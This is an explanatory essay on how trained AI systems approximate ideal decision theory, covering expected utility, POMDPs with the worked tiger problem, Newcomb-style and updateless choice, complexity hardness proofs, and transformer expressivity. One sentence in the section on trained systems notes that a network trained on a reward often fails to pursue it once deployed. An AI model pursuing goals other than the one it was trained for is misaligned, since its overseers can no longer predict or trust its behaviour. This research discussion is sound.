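# Which tractable approximations of ideal decision theory trained AI systems implement

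## What ideal decision theory asks an agent to compute

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. Its standard form, expected utility theory, describes an agent that has a probability for everything relevant to the choice and a number for how good each outcome would be, and that combines the two without using any time or memory. No physical system works this way, but the ideal agent has become the usual standard in artificial intelligence. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) calls expected utility the field's de facto theory of rationality and describes common learning algorithms as approximations to it. Modern AI systems, however, learn their behaviour through training, and nobody programs the ideal calculations into them. Finding out which of those calculations they reproduce, and how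 roughly, requires first identifying each one.

### Expected utility, beliefs and policies

The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a is an act and s ranges over the possible states of the world,

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s if a) · U(a, s)

The ideal agent calculates this total for every act open to it and takes one with the highest. The words "if a" matter because an act can change the probabilities of outcomes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He mistakenly holds the probability of passing fixed when studying would raise it.

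Probabilities should also change with evidence, and Bayes' rule fixes how. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e)

P(h) is the prior, the probability before the evidence came in. The rule raises the probability of those hypotheses that made the evidence likely.

Most decisions come in sequences, and the agent often cannot see the state of the world directly. The usual model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of hidden states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, the probabilities T(s′ | s, a) with which an action moves the world from state s to state s′, and the probabilities O(o | s′, a) of the observations that follow. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate it with a robot that has lost its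 way in an office building and is almost certain that it stands in the same corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. A single best guess would serve the robot badly, because how unsure it is determines whether it should stop to look for a landmark. It needs a belief state, which is a probability distribution b over the hidden states. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief state b′:

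b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of each possible next state, given the old belief and the action. The factor O adjusts that probability for what the agent has just observed, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for every situation or history. In principle the best action could depend on everything the agent has ever seen and done. In a POMDP it need not, because the belief state already contains all that the past can tell about the present state. The value of a belief state to an agent that acts optimally from then on is therefore

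V(b) = maxₐ ( r(b, a) + γ · Σₒ P(o | b, a) · V(b′) )

where r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward and γ is a discount on later rewards, equal to 1 if the agent does not discount. This one line contains most of the work of an ideal agent. It has to update its beliefs exactly to get b′. It has to predict the consequences of each action to get the probabilities of the observations. The "max" is a search over all actions, at this step and, since V appears again on the right, at every later step too. And the agent can only pick a maximum if it compares all outcomes, however unlike each other, by one utility function. (Why an agent's preferences should fit a single such function at all is a matter for the axioms behind the theory.)

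### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues work through a problem small enough to solve by hand. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the safe door gives +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After each opening, the tiger moves to a random door and play continues. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) uses a simpler variant that ends when the agent first opens a door. Suppose the agent may listen as often as it likes, does not discount future rewards, and must eventually open a door.

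At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so opening either one is worth (10 − 100) / 2 = −45. The agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. Its belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85, so the right-hand door is probably safe, but opening it is still worth only 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If a second sound also comes from the left, the belief rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), about 0.970, and opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7. If the second sound comes from the right, the belief returns to 0.5. The only part of the history that matters is how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other.

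| Lead of one side over the other | Belief that the tiger is on that side | Value of opening the opposite door now | Value, from the start, of always opening at this lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 | +5.2 |
| 4 | 0.999 | +9.9 | +4.2 |

The last column subtracts the average penalty for all the listening needed to reach the lead, including sounds that cancel each other out. The best rule is to wait for a lead of three, although opening at a lead of two already has a positive expected value.

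An agent finds this rule only if it looks far enough ahead. An agent that has heard one sound might compare opening a door now, worth −6.5, with listening exactly once more and then opening. The second sound cannot improve its choice. If it matches the first, the agent opens the same door as before, and if it doesn't, neither door is better than the other. Listening once more is therefore worth −7.5, so the agent opens a door now. If the agent instead considers up to two more listens, waiting is worth about +2.1. Both calculations use the same exact beliefs and the same utilities, and differ only in how far ahead they look.

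In the repeated game, with discounting, Kaelbling and colleagues find that a lead of two is best, since further listening also delays the next reward. Even there, a four-step plan must fix an action for the start and for every sequence of sounds that might follow. That makes 15 points with three possible actions at each, so there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, possible plans. Ortega and colleagues describe perfect rationality as a procedure that evaluates every candidate policy in turn and keeps the best. Better algorithms discard most of the useless plans early, but nobody has an efficient exact method for POMDPs in general.

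### Newcomb's problem and updateless choice

The tiger's position does not depend on what the agent is going to do. In other problems, the state of the world is correlated with the agent's choice without being an effect of it, which makes "P(s if a)" ambiguous. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars. An opaque box holds a million dollars if a reliable predictor has foreseen that the agent will take only the opaque box, and nothing if the predictor has foreseen that the agent will take both. In evidential decision theory (EDT), "P(s if a)" is an ordinary conditional probability, so the agent should choose the act that would be the best news to learn it had chosen. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected value of taking one box is 990,000 dollars and that of taking both is 11,000. In causal decision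 theory (CDT), only the act's effects count. The prediction has already been made and the agent cannot change what is in the box, so taking both is better by 1,000 dollars whatever the predictor foresaw. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, describes the dispute as one over whether we should act only for the sake of what we might bring about, or whether a high correlation between the act and something desirable is motive enough.

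Such cases, known as Newcomb-like problems, can arise without an uncanny predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two isolated players each do better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. If the players are psychological twins and know it, each one's choice is strong evidence about the other's, and EDT and CDT again recommend different choices. Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they can still accept that an agent who expects to face the problem would do well to develop a disposition to take one box.

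Updateless choice takes that last thought further and evaluates dispositions only. Wei Dai proposed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In the version that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out, the agent considers every mapping f from possible inputs to outputs, that is, every policy, and scores it before looking at any input:

EU(f) = Σ P(E if the agent implements f) · U(E)

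with the sum running over whole histories E of the world. It then follows the best-scoring policy whatever it observes. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) is the usual case in which this makes a difference. Omega, an honest and accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On heads it pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid up on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950 dollars. Once the coin has come up tails, paying is a pure loss. Agents that follow CDT or EDT refuse at that point, according to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, even though they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. An updateless agent pays.

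Choosing the best policy in advance can lead to the same actions as updating by Bayes' rule. Dai considers an agent that must predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls, and shows that the policy with the best average score is to report the share of red among the balls that remain, as updating would. In the single-round tiger problem, the best policy fixed in advance is to open at a lead of three, which is also what updating recommends. The two methods give different answers when something, such as Omega's payment, depends on what the agent would have done in a situation that did not arise.

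### Trained systems

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, arranged in layers. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce a measured error. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word or word-fragment of a text, usually with further training afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the training process scores a system's actions with a numerical reward and adjusts the weights to increase that reward. A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output through a fixed number of layers in sequence. A language model can produce a chain of thought, which is text that it generates and then uses as input while working towards an answer. Below, "trained system" means the network together with any chain of thought it produces.

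This recipe does not build in a belief state, a search procedure or a utility function. Even the reward does not simply become the system's goal. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026) points out that a network trained to maximize some reward often does not pursue it once deployed, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

### Three senses of "approximates"

People who say a trained system approximates the ideal agent may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

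In one sense, a system approximates ideal decision theory if its choices, or the payoffs they earn, come close to the ideal agent's over some range of problems. Researchers can check this directly wherever they can compute the exact answer, but it doesn't tell them how the system makes its choices. For example, Kaelbling and colleagues show that a simple counter plays the repeated tiger game optimally. It tracks how many more times the tiger has been heard behind one door than behind the other, and when the difference reaches two, it opens the door where the tiger has been heard less. The counter doesn't store probabilities, make predictions or compare outcomes, because the algorithm that produced it did all of that beforehand.

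A stronger claim is that the system's internal algorithm is a simplified version of the ideal calculation, perhaps with coarser beliefs, fewer options or a shallower search. Support for this claim has to come from inside the network, so researchers train probes, simple classifiers that read a quantity such as a probability from the network's internal activations. They then change those activations to see whether the behaviour changes as it should. A simplified algorithm does not guarantee good outputs. In the tiger problem, the agent that looks one listen ahead updates its beliefs exactly and still loses 7.5 on average.

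The weakest claim is that an agent's behaviour can be described as if it followed the ideal, given suitable beliefs and utilities. This claim alone is nearly empty because, as Ortega and colleagues remark, one can construct for any policy an objective that it optimizes. It has more content when the beliefs and utilities are simple and fixed in advance, because the description could then turn out to be false. Even then, it does not describe the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Levine discusses a theorem by Richens and Everitt on agents that choose nearly optimally under a wide range of changes to their environment. Given such an agent's utility function, one can recover an approximate causal model of the environment from its choices. The theorem does not establish whether the agent represents that model internally.

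In a small experiment, a model's behavior fit two different accounts of what it was computing. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, play 40 rounds of the tiger problem. With only the latest sound in its prompt, the model opened a door after a single listen every time and chose correctly in 32 rounds, for an average return of −12. When a separate program supplied the exact belief state instead, the model listened 1.45 more times on average and chose correctly in 38. An exact reasoner with a horizon of one listen would open a door as early as the model did in the first condition, but so would a system that used no probabilities and simply trusted the last sound. The improvement suggests that the model lacked the belief state rather than the ability to weigh payoffs, though 40 rounds with an old model are weak evidence.

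Changing the game might settle such a question. If listening is right only 65% of the time, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the best policy in the repeated game is to wait for a lead of five before opening a door. A system that recomputes its policy from the new accuracy would wait for that lead, while one that had only learned to count to two would still open a door at two. More rounds of the original game would not settle the question because, as Levine notes, two mechanisms that agree on the training distribution can disagree beyond it, and a test drawn from that distribution cannot tell them apart.

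## How hard the ideal is to compute, and what the hardness proofs cover

An exact solution to the tiger problem fits on a page, but larger decision problems can take more work to solve exactly than any computer could do. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how this work grows, has results on every part of the ideal: updating beliefs, planning, and choosing consistently by one utility function. Most are proofs that no fast method works on every problem of a given kind. A trained system faces only some of those problems and may not need the best answer to them, so researchers disagree about how much the proofs imply about such a system.

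### Easy, hard and undecidable problems

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, where n is the length of its input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves on every input. At a billion steps a second and n = 100, an algorithm that needs n² steps takes a hundred-thousandth of a second, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 40 trillion years.

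NP contains the problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution, whether or not a polynomial-time algorithm can find one. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any assignment of values to n true-or-false variables makes a given logical formula true. Checking one assignment is fast, but there are 2ⁿ of them, and nobody knows a method that is fast on all formulas. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The usual proof is a reduction, which is a fast translation of SAT, or another problem known to be NP-hard, into the new problem.

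These hardness proofs all assume that P ≠ NP, which remains unproved. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, cites a 2018 poll in which 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed this is true.

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP. The hardest problems in a class are "complete" for it, and the typical PSPACE-complete problem resembles deciding whether a player can force a win in a game, whatever the opponent does. A winning strategy may be too long to write down and check. Undecidable problems are harder still, because no algorithm answers them correctly on every input, even with unlimited time and memory.

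### Belief updating

In the tiger problem, Bayes' rule takes a few multiplications. With S hidden states, an update takes about S² multiplications, which is manageable unless each state combines the values of many variables. A medical model with 40 yes-or-no diseases and symptoms has 2⁴⁰ states, about a trillion. Modellers write such distributions compactly as Bayesian networks, graphs in which each variable has a small table of probabilities given the few variables that directly influence it. Even so, Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities from such a network is NP-hard.

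The reduction turns a SAT formula with n variables into a Bayesian network. Each variable becomes a fair coin toss, further nodes compute whether each part of the formula is true, and a final node computes whether the whole formula is true. The probability that the final node is true equals the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ. This probability is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a fast algorithm for computing it would also solve SAT quickly.

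Guaranteeing an estimate within a factor of two of the true probability would be just as hard, since the estimate would still separate zero from everything else. An estimate within 0.01 of the truth is easy to get in this case by simulating the coin tosses tens of thousands of times and counting the results. But this only works when there is no evidence to account for, and belief updating always involves evidence. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating conditional probabilities is NP-hard for any guaranteed error below one half.

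Estimating conditional probabilities with an error below one half is enough to find an assignment that satisfies the formula, if one exists. The first step is to estimate the probability that the first variable is true, given that the formula is true. If only one value of that variable fits this evidence, the right answer is 0 or 1, so the estimate falls on the correct side of one half. Fixing the variable at its likelier value and repeating the process for each remaining variable therefore produces a satisfying assignment. Simulation doesn't help, because almost every simulated run may contradict the evidence.

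### Planning

If the agent can always see the state, it faces an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that solving MDPs is P-complete, so an exact solution takes polynomial time in the number of states, though that number may be exponential in the number of variables. They also proved that solving partially observable MDPs (POMDPs) with a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete.

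The tiger problem, with three actions and two possible sounds, shows how fast the number of plans grows.

| Steps in the plan | Points at which the plan fixes an action | Possible plans | Beliefs that a recursive search visits | Different beliefs among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 43 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | about 14 million | 259 | 7 |
| 5 | 31 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ | 1,555 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10⁴⁸⁸ | about 12 million | 19 |

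The equation for V(b) allows a recursive search that avoids listing all the plans. The search tries each action, considers each sound that might follow, and repeats the process from the resulting belief. The number of beliefs it visits still grows exponentially, by a factor of about six per step, but the search has to store only the sequence of actions and sounds it is currently following. This is why the problem lies within PSPACE. The last column is small because, in the tiger problem, the lead of one side over the other summarizes the whole history. A program that stores the value of each lead avoids the exponential growth. Other POMDPs have no such short summary of the past, and unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time method solves them all.

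*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, by Madani, Hanks and Condon, proves that the problem is undecidable for essentially any agent that acts over an infinite or indefinite period and has only probabilistic information about the state. No algorithm can always determine whether such an agent has a plan whose chance of success exceeds a given threshold. The result extends to discounted rewards, but there it rules out only the exact answer. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, rewards after the first hundred steps carry less than 0.003% of the total weight, so an agent can ignore them and still bound its error.

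These results assume that the agent already has a correct model of its environment. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, has to learn one. It considers every computable environment, gives more prior weight to those that shorter programs can generate, updates by Bayes' rule and chooses actions that maximize expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable because its exact beliefs depend on which programs ever produce a given output, and no algorithm can determine that in general. Updateless choice is at least as hard as ordinary planning because it includes ordinary planning as a special case.

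### Consistent preferences and choice bracketing

Even a single round of choice with known probabilities can be intractable if it involves many decisions at once. Camara models an agent that faces n decisions, each with a short list of k options, where every option is a lottery over amounts of something. The agent may combine the options freely, and its utility can depend on all n results together. Writing down the menu takes roughly n × k entries, but the menu contains kⁿ joint plans. For 40 yes-or-no decisions, that is 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. If the utility function is additive, meaning that

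u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

then the agent can find the best option for each decision separately, which takes only 80 evaluations. Economists call it choice bracketing when someone decides separately on matters that an ideal agent would decide jointly. With an additive utility function, bracketing loses nothing.

Camara calls choices rational if they maximize expected utility for some continuous utility function, and tractable if an algorithm can produce them in polynomial time on every menu of this kind. Suppose an agent's choices are both rational and tractable, and the agent is indifferent to swapping the results of two decisions. If P ≠ NP, its utility function must be additive, so it chooses exactly as an agent that brackets its choices would. For example, an investor who cares only about total income treats all sources of income alike, and a utility function of total income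 is additive across sources only if it is linear. If the investor's choices are tractable, the investor must therefore be indifferent to risk or fail to maximize expected utility on some menus.

The proof relies on the fact that some decisions have to be coordinated. In one of Camara's examples, someone chooses, for each of two fruits, whether to receive it if a coin lands heads or if it lands tails. They can eat only one fruit before the other spoils. Choosing heads for one fruit and tails for the other guarantees something to eat, which is worth 1. Choosing the same side for both gives only a half chance of eating, so it is worth 0.5. Someone who considers each fruit separately has no reason to prefer heads or tails.

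With more decisions, the same structure can encode a logical formula. Suppose a formula consists of clauses of the form "this or that", and one clause is drawn at random. Each decision sets one variable to true or false, and scores 1 if that setting makes the drawn clause true and 0 otherwise. The utility is the highest single score, so the expected utility equals the share of clauses that are true. Maximizing that share is an NP-hard problem called MAX 2-SAT. Camara shows that for every symmetric utility function that is not additive, either MAX 2-SAT or the corresponding minimization problem can be translated into a choice problem in a similar way.

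Without the symmetry assumption, a tractable agent can take some connections between decisions into account. For example, a person's choice of city affects how useful snow boots and gasoline will be, but these two purchases have little to do with each other. The person can work out the best purchases for each city and then compare the cities. Camara calls the general form of this procedure dynamic choice bracketing. Whether it is enough depends on a graph that links any two decisions whose contributions to utility cannot be separated. Expected utility maximization is tractable only if this graph stays sparse as decisions are added, meaning that the largest fully connected graph obtainable from it by deleting nodes and merging linked ones grows no faster than the logarithm of n. This version of the result relies on a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

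An agent's real goal may not be additive. Suppose an agent makes 40 decisions, values the square root of the total it receives, and faces 42 equally likely states of the world. Each decision has two options. The "shared" option yields 1 in two of the states, which are the same for all 40 decisions. The "separate" option yields 1 in a single state unique to that decision. Each shared option looks better on its own because it is twice as likely to yield 1. But an agent that takes all 40 shared options usually gets nothing and occasionally gets 40, for an expected value of (2/42) × √40, about 0.30. If it takes the shared option once and the separate option 39 times, its expected value is (2 + 39)/42, about 0.98. With 10,000 decisions, always taking the shared option would achieve only about 2% of the best possible value.

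Switching to another consistent utility function cannot solve this problem in general. For the square-root goal and many others, Camara proves that every agent with rational and tractable choices does arbitrarily badly on some menus as the number of decisions grows. The proof assumes slightly more than P ≠ NP. A simple greedy heuristic does much better. It goes through the decisions in order and picks each option given the choices already made, as if all later decisions would add nothing. In the example, it takes the shared option first. A second shared option would add only 2(√2 − 1)/42, or about 0.83/42, while a separate option would add 1/42, so the heuristic takes separate options from then on and reaches 0.98.

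If the goal never decreases with larger payments and has diminishing returns, the greedy heuristic guarantees at least half of the best possible value. However, its choices do not maximize expected utility for any continuous utility function. An agent can improve on the heuristic by computing both the bracketed plan and the greedy plan and keeping the better one, but then the utility function that would explain its choices changes from menu to menu. A limited agent may therefore achieve more of what it wants by violating the axioms of expected utility, so inconsistent choices are weak evidence that a system has no stable goal.

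People do seem to bracket narrowly. In laboratory experiments, *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classed 68–78% of subjects as narrow bracketers and 6–13% as broad ones. Intractability can explain this at most indirectly, because the theorems concern how effort grows with the number of decisions and don't show that any fixed menu is hard. As Camara points out, an algorithm can store the best answer to each menu on any finite list and look it up. A trained network might do the same for problems that were common in its training data.

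### Whether approximation is enough

The fact that real minds and machines only approximate the ideal does not dispose of these hardness results, because approximation can be intractable too. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) makes this argument about Bayesian models of the mind. Cognitive scientists had defended such models against the charge of intractability by proposing that the brain approximates the calculations. The letter cites proofs that the calculations in these models are also intractable to approximate. Brains may still use sampling or other heuristics, but describing an intractable model as approximate does not by itself make it tractable.

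The argument depends on what counts as an approximation. In computer science, an approximation algorithm typically guarantees, for every input, an output whose value is within some bound of the best one (Kwisthout, 2015). A heuristic that is nearly right on 99% of the cases it is used on and badly wrong on the rest offers no such guarantee, but it could still be very useful, and the hardness proofs do not rule it out.

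The hardness proofs imply that anyone who proposes a tractable approximation should specify the inputs on which it works. For Bayesian networks, some of these inputs are known. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that exact inference becomes tractable if each variable has only a few possible values and the network has low tree-width, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. The simplest case is a chain in which each variable depends only on the one before. For a chain of 40 yes-or-no variables, an algorithm can pass a pair of numbers from each variable to the next and finish in a few hundred operations, without listing the roughly one trillion joint states. Problems of this kind are called fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that the running time may grow very quickly with one parameter, here the tree-width, but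 grows only polynomially with everything else. Camara's dynamic choice bracketing is tractable for the same reason, with the density of links between decisions as the parameter.

Less is known about when approximate inference is tractable but exact inference is not. This matters for trained systems because their beliefs are presumably never exact. If a network performs well on a family of inference problems, it may have a good approximate method, or the problems may just be easy.

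Other critics doubt that worst-case results matter much in practice. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* responds to the argument that AI won't do much better than humans at real tasks because the computation required rises too steeply. It calls the premises questionable and says the argument ignores additional resources, constant factors, and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI because its results mainly concern deterministic, fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. Partial success is also often enough. In the single-round tiger problem, for example, opening a door at a lead of two rather than three still earns 4.0 of a possible 5.2.

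DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the structures of most natural proteins well, and the company has released about 200 million predictions. Some people had inferred that computers would never make much progress on this problem, because finding the lowest-energy shape of a chain is NP-hard in simplified models of folding. AlphaFold's success doesn't contradict that proof, because natural proteins have evolved to fold reliably and so are not a random sample of the difficult cases. AlphaFold could also learn from many known structures. Neural networks also play Sokoban well, although this box-pushing puzzle is PSPACE-complete in general.

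Hardness is not always confined to rare cases. Modern cryptography relies on problems that seem to be hard on nearly every random instance. A problem's complexity class also gives some indication of how hard it will be in practice. Sorting a list is easy, for example, and simulating a large quantum system on an ordinary computer is usually hard. The view in *10 quick takes about AGI* is therefore too strong. A hardness proof justifies the prediction that any fast system will fail on some cases, or at least fall short of the guarantee in question, but it doesn't show how often the system will encounter those cases.

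### The AI-by-Learning theorem

The most ambitious use of complexity theory against trained systems concerns training itself. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, set out to prove that producing human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw perfect samples from a distribution D of situations and the behaviour that humans show in them, and who can use any learning method, present or future. Her task, AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

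Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation with a description of length n, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours a human might show in s. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, so A has to beat chance by only a small margin ε(n). Dr. Ingenia needs to succeed only with non-negligible probability, meaning a probability that shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n.

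The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The input is a set of samples that each pair a string with a single bit. It is guaranteed that either an efficient program of limited size predicts the bit perfectly or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the problem is to determine which. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would make this easy, because one could run it on the samples several times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and check whether any beat chance. So no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

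van Rooij and colleagues draw far-reaching conclusions from this. They argue that any AI system produced in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from human cognition in exponentially many situations, and that building human-like cognition piece by piece cannot help, because a tractable way to assemble the pieces would contradict the theorem. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in a psychology journal, relies on the same result in warning psychologists not to treat AI systems as minds.

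Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies an error in the step from the theorem to these conclusions. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the proof it can be any distribution that an efficient program can sample from. The reduction needs this generality because it gives the learning method samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn from every such distribution, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions can't be learned from examples. A method could fail on the artificial distributions and still learn from the human one.

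To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify these images is intractable, although neural networks do it well. Even learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than a medium grey would be intractable by the same proof. The logical mistake resembles calling a particular SAT formula hard because SAT is NP-complete. A fast algorithm can determine whether a formula is satisfiable if every clause in it has only two parts.

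van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, since they give Dr. Ingenia perfect data and ask very little of her program. But they also require her method to cope with arbitrary distributions, which may make her task harder than the real one. Without a proof that it does not, Guerzhoy argues, the result is no lower bound.

One possible repair is to argue that some human behaviour may be unlearnable, because people can follow algorithms, including cryptographic functions whose outputs nobody can learn to predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for such calculations, and that the learning problem may become easy if the data include their working or if code for the algorithm appears elsewhere in the data. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, the task becomes impossible for reasons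 that have little to do with human cognition. A successful repair would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for instance, learn quickly from photographs because their architecture suits the structure of natural images.

Guerzhoy's objection is decisive against applying the theorem to human behaviour, but it does not show that human behaviour is tractable to learn, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does. Evidence from existing systems also counts against one of van Rooij and colleagues' conclusions, that current AI systems fail to meet even the low standard in their definition. Language models train on text that people wrote in particular contexts, and they learn from these examples to predict the next word of unfamiliar human text far more often than chance. Writing is only one part of human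 behaviour, however, and success at any particular length cannot conflict with a result about unlimited n.

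## How much a neural network can compute before it answers

Hardness proofs apply to every kind of computer, but a neural network is also limited by its architecture, which fixes how many calculations it can do one after another before it produces an output. For a single forward pass, this limit is much tighter than polynomial time. A network can get around it by writing out intermediate steps or by relying on computation done during training.

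### What one forward pass can compute

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and represents each one as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens, and a second operation then transforms each token's numbers separately. Each layer processes all the tokens at once. A longer input adds work to each layer, but the number of layers is fixed, so the longest chain of calculations in which each depends on the one before stays the same length.

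The class TC⁰ describes shallow, parallel computation. It contains the yes-or-no problems that logic circuits can solve with a number of gates polynomial in the input length n and a depth that stays constant as n grows. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A gate may have any number of inputs. Such circuits can add, multiply and sort.

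Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer's forward pass stays within TC⁰ if its numbers have a precision of about log n bits for an input of n tokens, which is enough to record a position in the input. The proof replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit. Attention averages up to n numbers, which majority gates can do at constant depth. Since the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than is practical.

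A variant of the tiger problem shows what this rules out. In the original, the agent only has to count sounds, which a shallow circuit can do. Suppose instead that there are five doors, the agent knows where the tiger starts, and a keeper announces a series of swaps, such as "whatever is behind doors 2 and 5 changes places". The agent must work out where the tiger is after n swaps. With two doors, it would only need to know whether n is odd or even. For five doors, nobody knows a constant-depth shortcut. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, which includes simulating any machine with a finite number of states. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰.

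The theorem also limits planning. Planning in fully observed MDPs is P-complete, so any problem in P can be translated into an MDP using only logarithmic memory. Logarithmic memory is also enough to evaluate the circuits in Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem. So if a fixed-depth forward pass could solve every MDP, logarithmic memory would be enough to solve every problem in P, which few researchers believe. Nobody has ruled this out, however. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that even whether TC⁰ equals P is an open question.

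These limits apply to networks that must give exact answers on inputs of every size, and a real network may have enough layers for the inputs it receives. In the five-door problem, it could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a depth proportional to log n is enough for problems like this one and for finding whether two points in a graph are connected. In its experiments, the depth that transformers needed to learn the first kind of problem closely matched the theory. The planning result also assumes that the network receives a new MDP as its input. A network trained in a single environment could store that environment's best policy in its weights.

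### What chain of thought adds

A model that writes t tokens before its answer runs t more forward passes in sequence, and each pass can use everything written so far. In the five-door problem, it can write down which door the tiger is behind after each swap, which makes each step trivial.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that a transformer that writes intermediate tokens before it answers can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each token records one step of the machine, so t tokens are enough for t steps of computation. At each step, the transformer adds up the machine's past moves to get its current position on the tape, then looks up the symbol the machine last wrote there. Conversely, an ordinary program can reproduce the transformer's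 work in time that grows roughly as t² + n², where n is the length of the input.

How much a transformer gains by writing before it answers depends on how many tokens it writes. For an input of length n, writing on the order of log n tokens adds little, while writing on the order of n tokens is enough to simulate any finite-state machine. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which include every MDP but not every finite-horizon POMDP, unless P = PSPACE. In the tiger problem, a small POMDP, a model that wrote down every belief in a recursive search for a ten-step plan would need at least 12 million tokens.

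The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. It uses an idealized form of attention that ignores all but the highest-scoring tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is probably impractical.

### Looped and latent reasoning

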